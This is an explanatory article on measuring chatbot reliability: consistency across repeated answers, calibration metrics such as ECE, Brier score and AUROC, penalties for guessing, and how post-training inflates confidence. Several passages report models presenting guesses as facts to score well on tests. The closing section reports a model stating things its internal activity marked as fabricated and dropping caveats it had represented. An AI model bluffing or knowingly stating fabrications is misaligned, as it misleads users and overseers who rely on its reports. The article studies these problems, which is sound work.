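Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. A single run of a test cannot show how much this matters. Two chatbots could each score about 98 percent on a test of 1,000 questions. One might always miss the same 20, while the other has a 2 percent chance of missing any question, so its 20 or so errors change from run to run. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would cut the second chatbot's errors to about one per 1,000, but the first would still make all 20.

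Google DeepMind released a test of this kind of consistency on 24 November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe how they started with social-media posts that showed new models failing at simple tasks, then wrote new prompts that each required a single skill. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the prompt was easy to explain and solvable by anyone without special knowledge, and that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

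The finished test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family contains one original prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The main score, family pass^4, is the share of families in which a model answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for 16 right answers. DeepMind collected six answers per prompt, without web search or code. The usual way to score four attempts from six answers is to average over the 15 possible choices of four. A prompt with one wrong answer in six would pass in 5 of those 15.

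The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of answers right on a single try, but their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, with 97.8 and 92.4 percent. On family pass^4, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6 percent, although it could solve nearly every family at least once.

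These scores are below 98 percent, but they would be much lower if errors were independent. If each of Astra's answers had a separate 97.8 percent chance of being right, it would get all 16 right with a probability of 0.978^16, or about 70 percent. For the whole range from 96 to 98 percent, the same calculation gives 52 to 72 percent. All five models did better than that. With independent errors, Astra would have given at least one wrong answer in about 41 of the 136 families, but it did so in only about 10. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a small number of families.

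Kelly and colleagues also found that the top five models could solve every family at least once, which suggests that they failed at tasks they were able to do. Astra thus falls somewhere between the two imaginary chatbots. It has weak spots, as the first one does, but its answers within them vary, so asking again may help. A second answer that differs from the first is a good reason to check, while agreement is weaker evidence because a model can repeat a mistake.

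Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96 to 98 percent accuracy on one try can fail most multi-step tasks if small errors compound. If errors are independent, the model would fail more than half of tasks once they reach 17 steps at 96 percent accuracy, or 35 steps at 98 percent. The errors in DeepMind's results are bunched, which gives some reason to think that the failure rate would be lower for tasks made up of familiar steps and higher for tasks that include a step the model is weak at.

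The 92.4 percent figure does not apply to factual questions. The test's prompts, like SimpleQA's, were chosen because some model had failed them, which makes errors look more common than they are in general. The tasks also mostly involve looking, counting and following instructions, with little factual recall. Errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more than half of those came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image or from miscounting objects. Text-only prompts make up 42 percent of the test but at most 27 percent of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning also helped much more on text than on images.

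People also make mistakes on these prompts. At least three of four human raters answered each original prompt correctly, but Faisal reports that the raters averaged only 90.8 percent on a single attempt, less than the best models. With only 136 families in the sample, Astra's score of 92.4 percent has a Wilson confidence interval of roughly 87 to 96 percent. DeepMind calculated its own intervals by resampling whole families, because four versions of one task are not independent tests.

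For factual questions, the closest evidence comes from Full Fact, whose staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers on consistency, accuracy, timeliness, openness about sources and uncertainty, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Few answers failed on consistency, but in one case a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions, such as those on voter ID and asylum support.

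Ten weeks of daily answers to the 22 questions that the staff marked would come to 1,540 answers per chatbot. That is enough to show whether answers change from day to day, but it covers only 22 questions. Even a chatbot that got them all right every day could have an error rate of up to about 13 percent on other questions of the same kind.

### When the questions or the facts change

Every interval so far assumes that future questions come from the same pool as the tested ones, but a user's questions may be a different mix.

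Suppose that the 1,000 questions in the running example were 900 everyday questions, of which the chatbot got 5 wrong, and 100 specialist questions, of which it got 15 wrong. The chatbot is right 98 percent of the time overall, but a user who asks both kinds equally often would get about 78 wrong answers per 1,000, an accuracy of 92 percent. Publishing separate results for each kind of question would let this user estimate their own error rate, but only roughly. With 15 errors in 100, the true error rate on specialist questions could be anywhere from 9 to 23 percent, so the user could get anywhere from about 50 to about 120 wrong answers per 1,000.

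High scores on a broad set of tests may not carry over to a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. Those tasks demand much more than factual answers, so the result is weak evidence about error rates on factual questions.

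A test can also lose its value when its questions become public. If developers train a model on them, deliberately or not, the model's score rises without any improvement on other questions. For this reason, DeepMind published only 112 of its 544 prompts.

Answers can also become outdated as facts change. Those Full Fact found matter most when they affect someone's rights or benefits. SimpleQA cannot detect this kind of error because it uses only questions whose answers don't change. Several chatbots also gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Such an answer can be right for a reader in England and wrong for one in Scotland, so a grader needs to know where the reader lives to mark it properly.

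Existing tests also cannot include new falsehoods. In a separate analysis published in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims then circulating online. Several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its own articles on the claims, so chatbots' answers do not always reflect corrections available on the web.

Developers could keep an accuracy figure current by checking a fresh random sample of real conversations each month, which would cover new questions, new facts and new versions of the model. But each sample would again need about 2,300 answers for a good chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1 to 2 percent, and someone would have to check those answers against facts that may have changed since the month before.

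## Measuring whether confidence matches correctness

Users cannot tell which answers to doubt from an overall accuracy of 98 percent, even if it is measured perfectly. To find out whether a system's confidence helps them do so, researchers compare that confidence with a record of which answers were right and wrong, using several measures of calibration and discrimination.

Meteorologists developed some of these measures. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain is not wrong if the day stays dry, so one day cannot show whether the forecast was good. In 1950 Glenn Brier published a score for such forecasts in the *Monthly Weather Review*, and in 1973 Allan Murphy split it into parts, one of which measures calibration.

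The formal definition of calibration, as *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) gives it for language models, is

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

A test with a limited number of questions has few or no answers for most values of p, so researchers usually have to group answers with similar confidence.

### Two systems that are right 980 times

Suppose two systems each answer the 1,000 questions in the running example and get 980 right. System A assigns 98 percent confidence to every answer. System B assigns 99.9 percent to 900 answers, of which 899 are right, and 81 percent to the other 100, of which 81 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, apart from rounding.

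A user who can check 100 answers finds far more errors with System B. Checking the 100 answers marked 81 percent exposes 19 of its 20 errors. With System A, the user has no reason to check one answer before another, so 100 random checks would expose about 2 of its 20 errors.

### Calibration error

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If a system is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. System A has one point on the diagonal, and System B has two.

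Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the diagram into one number. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Some tests use a root-mean-square version, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

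Systems A and B both have an ECE of about zero, so it does not distinguish them. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that anyone can get a perfect ECE by replacing every confidence figure with the system's average accuracy. Doing this to System B would give it the same confidence figures as System A.

Wide bins can also hide overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out. Suppose a chatbot states 100 percent confidence on 500 answers and gets 480 right, then states 96 percent on another 500 and gets them all right. All 20 errors are among its most confident answers. With ten equal bins, every answer falls in the top one, where average confidence and accuracy are both 98 percent, so the ECE is zero. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses an extra bin for answers at exactly 100 percent, which would raise this chatbot's ECE to 0.04.

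Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. Average confidence minus accuracy does, but it can be zero for a system that is too sure of some answers and not sure enough of others.

### Scoring each answer separately

The Brier score avoids bins by comparing the confidence in each answer, c, with the outcome, y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

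Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. At 98 percent confidence, a right answer adds 0.0004 to the sum of squared errors and a wrong one adds 0.9604. System A's score is 0.0196.

A system cannot improve its expected Brier score by misstating its confidence. If the true chance of being right is p and the system states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest when q = p. Statisticians call such a score proper. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score rather than ECE as its main measure partly for this reason.

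Murphy's decomposition explains where a Brier score comes from. If a_k is the accuracy of the answers that share a confidence level c_k, n_k is their number and a is the overall accuracy, then the Brier score equals calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty, where

- calibration error = Σ (n_k / N) × (c_k − a_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (a_k − a)²
- uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. System A has only one level, so its resolution is zero and its score equals its uncertainty, 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. System B has the same uncertainty but a resolution of 0.0032, which lowers its score to 0.0164.

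That is a small difference in score for a large practical advantage. When accuracy is near 100 percent, Brier scores differ little between systems with good and bad confidence estimates. A System C that assigns 100 percent confidence to every answer and gets 980 of 1,000 right would score 0.0200, barely worse than System A. The score also combines accuracy with how well confidence matches correctness, so a more accurate system can score better even if its confidence is less informative.

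The log score reacts much more strongly to false certainty. It takes the probability that the system gave to what actually happened, which is c for a right answer and 1 − c for a wrong one, and averages the negative logarithms:

log score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

On the logarithmic score, System A gets 0.098 and System B gets 0.056, a reduction of 42 percent, compared with 16 percent on the Brier score. System C's score is infinite because it gave its wrong answers zero chance of being wrong, and the logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero. If it claimed 99.9 percent confidence in every answer, it would score 0.139, and each further 9 after the decimal point would add about 0.046.

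One wrong answer at 100 percent confidence makes the log score for the whole test infinite, however good the other answers are. Testers can avoid this by capping confidence at, say, 99.99 percent, but then the score depends on the cap they choose.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

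AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

An AUROC of 1 means confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 means it doesn't separate them at all. System A scores 0.5 because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied on confidence. System B has 980 × 20 = 19,600 such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 17,081 of them and the two tie in 2,438, which gives an AUROC of 0.93. The chatbot that was surest of its 20 wrong answers would score 0.24.

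AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so it works for ratings that are not percentages. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. For most models, effort or ability predicted failure better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, each model's best rating had an average AUROC about 8 to 10 points higher than confidence, though picking the best of seven ratings afterwards probably exaggerates the gap. On tasks that mainly require recalling facts, confidence and ability predicted failure best.

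Because AUROC depends only on how the confidence figures are ranked, it can be respectable when calibration is terrible. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling. They excluded 13 that turned out to be unclear, flawed or already solved. On the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 62 percent, but it solved only 9 (10 percent). The ECE was 0.51, and the Brier score of 0.35 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50 percent every time.

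The AUROC was 0.71, so the forecasts were still somewhat informative. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave itself at least a 75 percent chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use the forecasts to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve. With only nine successes, the AUROC is uncertain, and its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

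A user who wants to know how many errors remain after setting aside the doubtful answers needs a different measure, the risk-coverage curve. For any minimum confidence t, it plots two quantities against each other:

- coverage = answers with confidence of at least t / all answers
- risk = wrong answers with confidence of at least t / answers with confidence of at least t

If System B abstains on its 100 doubtful answers, its coverage falls to 90 percent and its risk falls from 2 percent to 0.11 percent. If it abstains on a random 50 of them, its risk is about 1.1 percent. System A has a risk of about 2 percent at any coverage, because it can only abstain at random. The risk-coverage curve does not show whether the stated percentages are accurate, and a system can have a lower curve because it makes fewer errors overall.

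The table compares the three systems. All of them are right on 980 answers.

| | System A: always 98% | System B: 99.9% or 81% | System C: always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | about 0 | 0.02 |
| Brier score | 0.0196 | 0.0164 | 0.0200 |
| Log score | 0.098 | 0.056 | infinite |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Risk at 90% coverage | 2% | 0.11% | 2% |
| Errors found in 100 checks | about 2 | 19 | about 2 |

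### Why calibration error shrinks as accuracy rises

System C's stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, yet its ECE is only 0.02. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the general rule that if a system always states the same confidence q and its accuracy a is no higher than q, then ECE = q − a. A system that always claims 100 percent confidence therefore has an ECE of 0.20 at 80 percent accuracy, 0.02 at 98 percent and 0.002 at 99.8 percent, even though its confidence is equally uninformative in all three cases.

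The same thing happens when confidence carries some information. Suppose a chatbot's average confidence is 99 percent when it is right and 95 percent when it is wrong, and it never states less than 90 percent. With ten equal-width bins, its ECE is 0.086 at 90 percent accuracy and 0.009 at 98 percent. Its AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the distributions of confidence among right answers and among wrong ones, which have not changed.

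OpenAI's models provided a real example of System C in 2025. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems. o1 and o3-mini reported an average confidence of 100 percent and were right about 96 percent of the time, so their root-mean-square calibration error was 4 percent. Their successor o3 was right 97 percent of the time but averaged only 84 percent confidence. Its error was 24 percent, so by this measure o1 and o3-mini looked six times better, even though they almost never expressed doubt.

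o3's doubts were not necessarily useful, however. Han and colleagues read its replies and found no obvious pattern in when it gave a low figure. When they changed the prompt to ask for an explanation of the confidence score, o3 gave none, but its calibration error fell from 24 to 9 percent. A calibration figure therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

On hard questions the distortion is reversed, and a model can improve its calibration score simply by stating lower confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, o3 had a calibration error of 34 percent, compared with 83 percent for o1. But when Han and colleagues replaced o3's stated confidence with random numbers from 0 to 100, the error was 36 percent, which was not significantly different from the original.

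For these reasons, *Truth in Contrast* (2026) interprets ECE only alongside the Brier score and AUROC. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) gives the same warning about high accuracy but still reports ECE because it is easy to interpret and allows comparison with earlier work. A simple safeguard is to compare a system's ECE with 1 minus its accuracy, which is the ECE it would have if it reported 100% confidence in every answer.

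### Too few errors to fill the bins

System B's stated confidence of 99.9 percent is much harder to verify than its stated confidence of 81 percent. One error in 900 answers gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.63 percent for the true error rate. The true rate could be six times the expected 0.1 percent, and the test would probably not reveal it. Telling a true accuracy of 99.9 percent from one of 99.8 percent would take about 10,000 answers given with 99.9 percent confidence.

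*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) explains that narrower bins reduce the bias from grouping unlike answers but make each bin's result noisier, because it rests on fewer answers. Models tend to state high confidence, so most answers fall into the top few bins. One remedy is to adapt the bin boundaries to the data, for example by putting the same number of answers in each bin.

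Equal bins don't solve the problem when errors are rare. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system's confidence is always close to 98 percent, and a tester sorts its 1,000 answers into ten bins of 100. The bins should average two errors each, but by chance some will contain none and others four or five. ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so these chance differences don't cancel. This system would have an average ECE of about 0.011, more than half of System C's 0.02.

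AUROC also becomes unstable with so few errors. If one more of System B's 20 errors fell among its 99.9 percent answers instead of its doubtful ones, its AUROC would drop from 0.93 to 0.91. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), models answered 108 multiple-choice questions about medical cases. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92 and GPT-4.1 mini had 0.79, but these figures are based on only about six and four wrong answers. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly, so it has no AUROC, because the measure requires both right and wrong answers.

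### Recent measurements

Most published measurements come from hard tests, where errors are common. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, asked five commercial models each question 50 times and compared two kinds of confidence. The first was the percentage the model stated, averaged over the 50 replies. The second was agreement, which they measured by finding the most common answer in half of the replies and checking how often it appeared in the other half. They split the replies because measuring agreement on the same replies used to pick the answer would have overstated it.

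The table compares the ECE of both on SimpleQA, without search, with the ECE of a model with the same accuracy that always claims certainty.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, agreement | ECE if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
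| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.77 |

Of the five models, only Opus 4.6 was much better calibrated than if it had claimed 100 percent confidence every time. The Gemini model, the most accurate, barely beat that baseline. Wang and colleagues counted replies without a readable percentage as 100 percent confident, which may have made some models look worse than they were.

Agreement among repeated answers was better calibrated than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and test. It was poorly calibrated for Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, where the most common answer made up about 84 percent of replies on average but the model was right only 48 percent of the time.

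*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, January 2025) reported accuracies below 10 percent and root-mean-square calibration errors of 82 to 93 percent for seven models. On Scale Labs' current *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the top model has an accuracy of 55 percent and a calibration error of 39 percent. Much of that improvement comes from accuracy alone, because a model that is right 55 percent of the time and always reports 100 percent confidence would have an error of about 45 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 46 percent accuracy, has an error of 51 percent, close to the 54 percent it would get by always reporting 100 percent confidence. The second-ranked model has almost the same accuracy but an error of only 20 percent. Its confidence may better separate its right answers from its wrong ones, or, like o3, it may just report lower confidence.

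In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions of varying difficulty, three times each, and asked for a percentage confidence with every answer. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Five models had Brier scores higher, and therefore worse, than the 0.1875 a model would get by guessing among the four options and always stating 25 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score among the models, 0.103.

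A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105, nearly the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini was right on 82.7 percent of the questions and the volunteer on 70.5 percent, so the uncertainty terms in Murphy's decomposition were 0.143 and 0.208. Subtracting each Brier score from its uncertainty term gives resolution minus calibration error, which was 0.040 for Gemini and 0.103 for the volunteer. The volunteer's confidence was therefore far more informative, and Gemini matched the volunteer's score by answering more questions correctly. One person is too few to represent people in general.

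Whether a model is overconfident also depends on how hard the questions are. Across 11 models from 2024 and 2025, Michael and colleagues found an average confidence of 88 percent and an accuracy of 79 percent. In one of their tests, models estimated the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, then gave the chance that the estimate was within a certain number of years. The models were overconfident when the margin was one year, with a stated confidence of 34 percent against a true chance of 10 percent, calculated from official US life tables. They were underconfident when the margin was 20 years, with a stated confidence of 81 percent against a true chance of 92 percent.

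Newer models may be better calibrated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by as much as 29 points among models tested in June. Among the models tested in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points below. Both models were 8 to 9 points more confident when right than when wrong. But spotting fake portraits is a different task from answering factual questions, and an average gap near zero can occur when overconfidence on some answers cancels out underconfidence on others.

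None of these results establishes how reliable a chatbot's stated confidence is on everyday questions that it answers correctly 98 percent of the time. At that accuracy, even rounding the confidence figures matters. In the life-expectancy test, 91 percent of the figures from models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5, as were 61 percent of those from reasoning models. If System B rounded its figures to the nearest multiple of 5, 99.9 percent would become 100 and 81 would become 80. Its AUROC would still be 0.93, and a user could still find 19 of the 20 errors by checking 100 answers. But the system would assign 100 percent confidence to the one remaining error, which would make its log score infinite.

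## Why chatbots sound surer than they should, and what corrects it

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore always scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers teach their models to present guesses as facts by tuning them to do well on such tests.

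### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in an exam. If two models have the same knowledge, one that always guesses will score higher than one that abstains when unsure. Nine of the ten widely used tests the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair reply containing invented facts.

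Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × k

This is above zero only when p / (1 − p) is greater than k, so a tester who wants answers only above some threshold t sets k = t / (1 − t). For a threshold of 98 percent, the penalty is 0.98 / 0.02 = 49 points. The table shows the average score for answering at three chances of being right.

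| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | 60% chance of being right | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 49 | 98% | −19.00 | −1.50 | 0.50 |

A penalty of 49 points per wrong answer rewards a chatbot for withholding the answers it is most likely to get wrong. In the running example, a chatbot that answers all 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong scores 980 − 20 × 49 = 0, the same as one that answers nothing. System B is equally accurate, but 19 of its 20 errors are among 100 doubtful answers. If it abstained on those 100, it would score 899 − 49 = 850.

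Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the confidence threshold in the instructions, so that a model can answer freely when the threshold is 50 percent and sparingly when it is 98. Testers could then run the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should. They also want the penalty for wrong answers included in the mainstream tests that developers compete on, because they doubt that another specialised hallucination test would change much while the main tests still reward guessing.

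However, a large penalty magnifies every fault in a test. If 3 percent of the answer key is wrong, a system that answers all 1,000 questions correctly loses 49 points on each of 30 questions and scores 970 − 1,470 = −500, far below the score of a system that declines every question. Even with a perfect key, the score of a system with 98 percent accuracy would typically vary by about 220 points by chance, depending on which questions were chosen.

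Test scores are also unlikely to fully explain guessing, because models that face the same public tests abstain at very different rates. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon leaves at least about a third of the questions without a full answer, while Claude Fable 5.2 leaves about 9 percent. Developers evidently have some control over how often their models guess.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that, on the public questions from AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57, or 57 more right answers than wrong ones per 100 questions. This was slightly below Mythos 5's score, but within the margin of error. If its other answers were no better or worse than before, about half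 of the extra ones must have been right.

Whether that counts as progress depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. It is an improvement if only accuracy counts. With a penalty of one point, the extra answers roughly cancel out, and with a penalty of 49, every two of them, one right and one wrong, would lower the score by 48 points. The earlier Fable 5 had a similar profile. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one.

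### Facts that appear only once

Scoring rules can explain why a model states its guesses, but not why so many are wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Some of what it learns, such as spelling, follows a pattern, but birthdays do not. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

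Their proof relies on the fact that any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. A model that almost never produced false statements would classify statements well. But nobody can tell a true birthday from a false one without having seen it or something that implies it, so a model that imitates text containing many birthdays must sometimes produce false ones. If half the statements to be classified are valid, the model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying.

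To estimate how many facts a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear in the record only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. Likewise, if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model, meaning one that has been through pretraining only, should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, is

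error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts that appear once, m is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the statistics of the text. With s at 20 percent, 364 possible wrong dates and δ at zero, the minimum error rate is about 18 percent for 100 million examples but only about 8 percent for one million.

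This does not mean that chatbots must hallucinate, because the result covers only base models and facts that cannot be worked out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could use a database of answers and a calculator to build a system that never hallucinates, as long as it said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would have a large δ, because it would no longer imitate ordinary text. But δ does not measure whether a chatbot's stated confidence matches its record, so a chatbot could in principle be well calibrated in that usual sense and still decline to invent birthdays. Web search can also find a fact that appeared only once in training, although a chatbot is still rewarded for guessing when the search fails.

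*Innovation* (2026) notes a limit of the framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala used for an earlier version of the result. In that framework, a fact is whatever the source of the training documents contains. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 paper assumes that the training text contains no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher because models also copy mistakes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical".

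Even so, by this argument, the 20 errors in the running example are more likely to involve facts that few documents mention. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because so many documents mention it, but they are much more likely to get a date wrong if it appears only in a single obituary. Users can often guess which kind of fact they are asking about.

### What later training does to confidence

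After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer. This stage, called post-training, usually includes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good replies. In 2023, OpenAI reported how reinforcement learning affected GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions. Before it, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options closely matched how often those options were correct. Afterwards, they matched much less well.

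Post-training can make a model more confident even when the evidence has not changed. Suppose that, on many questions like the one about 1911 and 1912, the available evidence makes the first date right 60 percent of the time. Pretraining penalises a model by the log score, which is best on average when the model gives the two dates probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. If post-training then gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, a model that picks the first date with probability q earns 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) points on average. This is highest when q is 1, so the reward pushes the probability from 60 percent towards 100.

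*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured calibration in six openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The study used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and compared each model's probabilities for all four options with the right answers. Post-training raised accuracy by about 4 points but worsened calibration, increasing the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the chat format, which marks off the user's words from the model's, raised accuracy by another point and ECE to 0.22.

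The researchers then tested whether models favour answers that appear to be their own. They showed each model a question and one of its four answer options, placed either in the model's part of the conversation or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared to be their own. The gap averaged 15.8 points when confidence was read from internal probabilities, 18.1 points when the model stated a percentage, and 26.8 points when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" refers to these percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

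Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100 percent. Depending on the method, the total was between 198 and 315 percent when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135 and 243 percent when they appeared as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right.

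They also cite two explanations from earlier research for why post-training causes overconfidence in general. Developers often use a second model, trained on human ratings, to score replies during reinforcement learning, and these reward models tend to give confident replies higher scores whether or not they are right. Training on people's preferences can also concentrate probability on one answer and leave little for alternatives that may be correct.

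### Where overconfidence arises inside a model

Post-training may distort a model's stated confidence without erasing the information needed for a better estimate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* looked for that information in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers asked each question 50 times to measure the share of correct answers. They then fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts this share from the model's internal activity before it starts to answer. For one model, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share.

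A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A model could therefore contain a good estimate of its accuracy but state a figure that barely depended on it. In a related comparison, the patterns for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26, when the model only rated its chances of solving a problem. The similarity fell as low as −0.63 when the model also had to solve the problem in the same reply. Asking a chatbot for an answer and a percentage together may therefore produce a less reliable percentage, although nobody has shown that this finding holds for the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

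Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced the inflated confidence figures to particular components of two models with about 3 billion parameters. They took wrong answers that the model had rated highly, replaced each with the right answer without changing any other word, and measured which parts of the network altered its tendency to give high figures over low ones. Fewer than 0.6 percent of the connections were enough to reproduce most of that tendency, and cutting them removed 74 to 79 percent of it. The most important components were in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same across three different sets of questions.

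However, Zhao and colleagues searched for the components only in cases where inserting the right answer made the model's confidence drop sharply. This made the components easier to find, but other cases of overconfidence may have other causes.

Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 describes something similar in a far larger model. Using a tool that translates internal activity into words, researchers found cases where the model made something up while its internal activity represented the statement as fabricated. In other cases, the activity contained an important caveat that the reply left out. The researchers mostly examined conversations that monitoring had flagged as concerning in an early version of the model, so these cases cannot show how common the problem is.

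### Rescaling the probabilities

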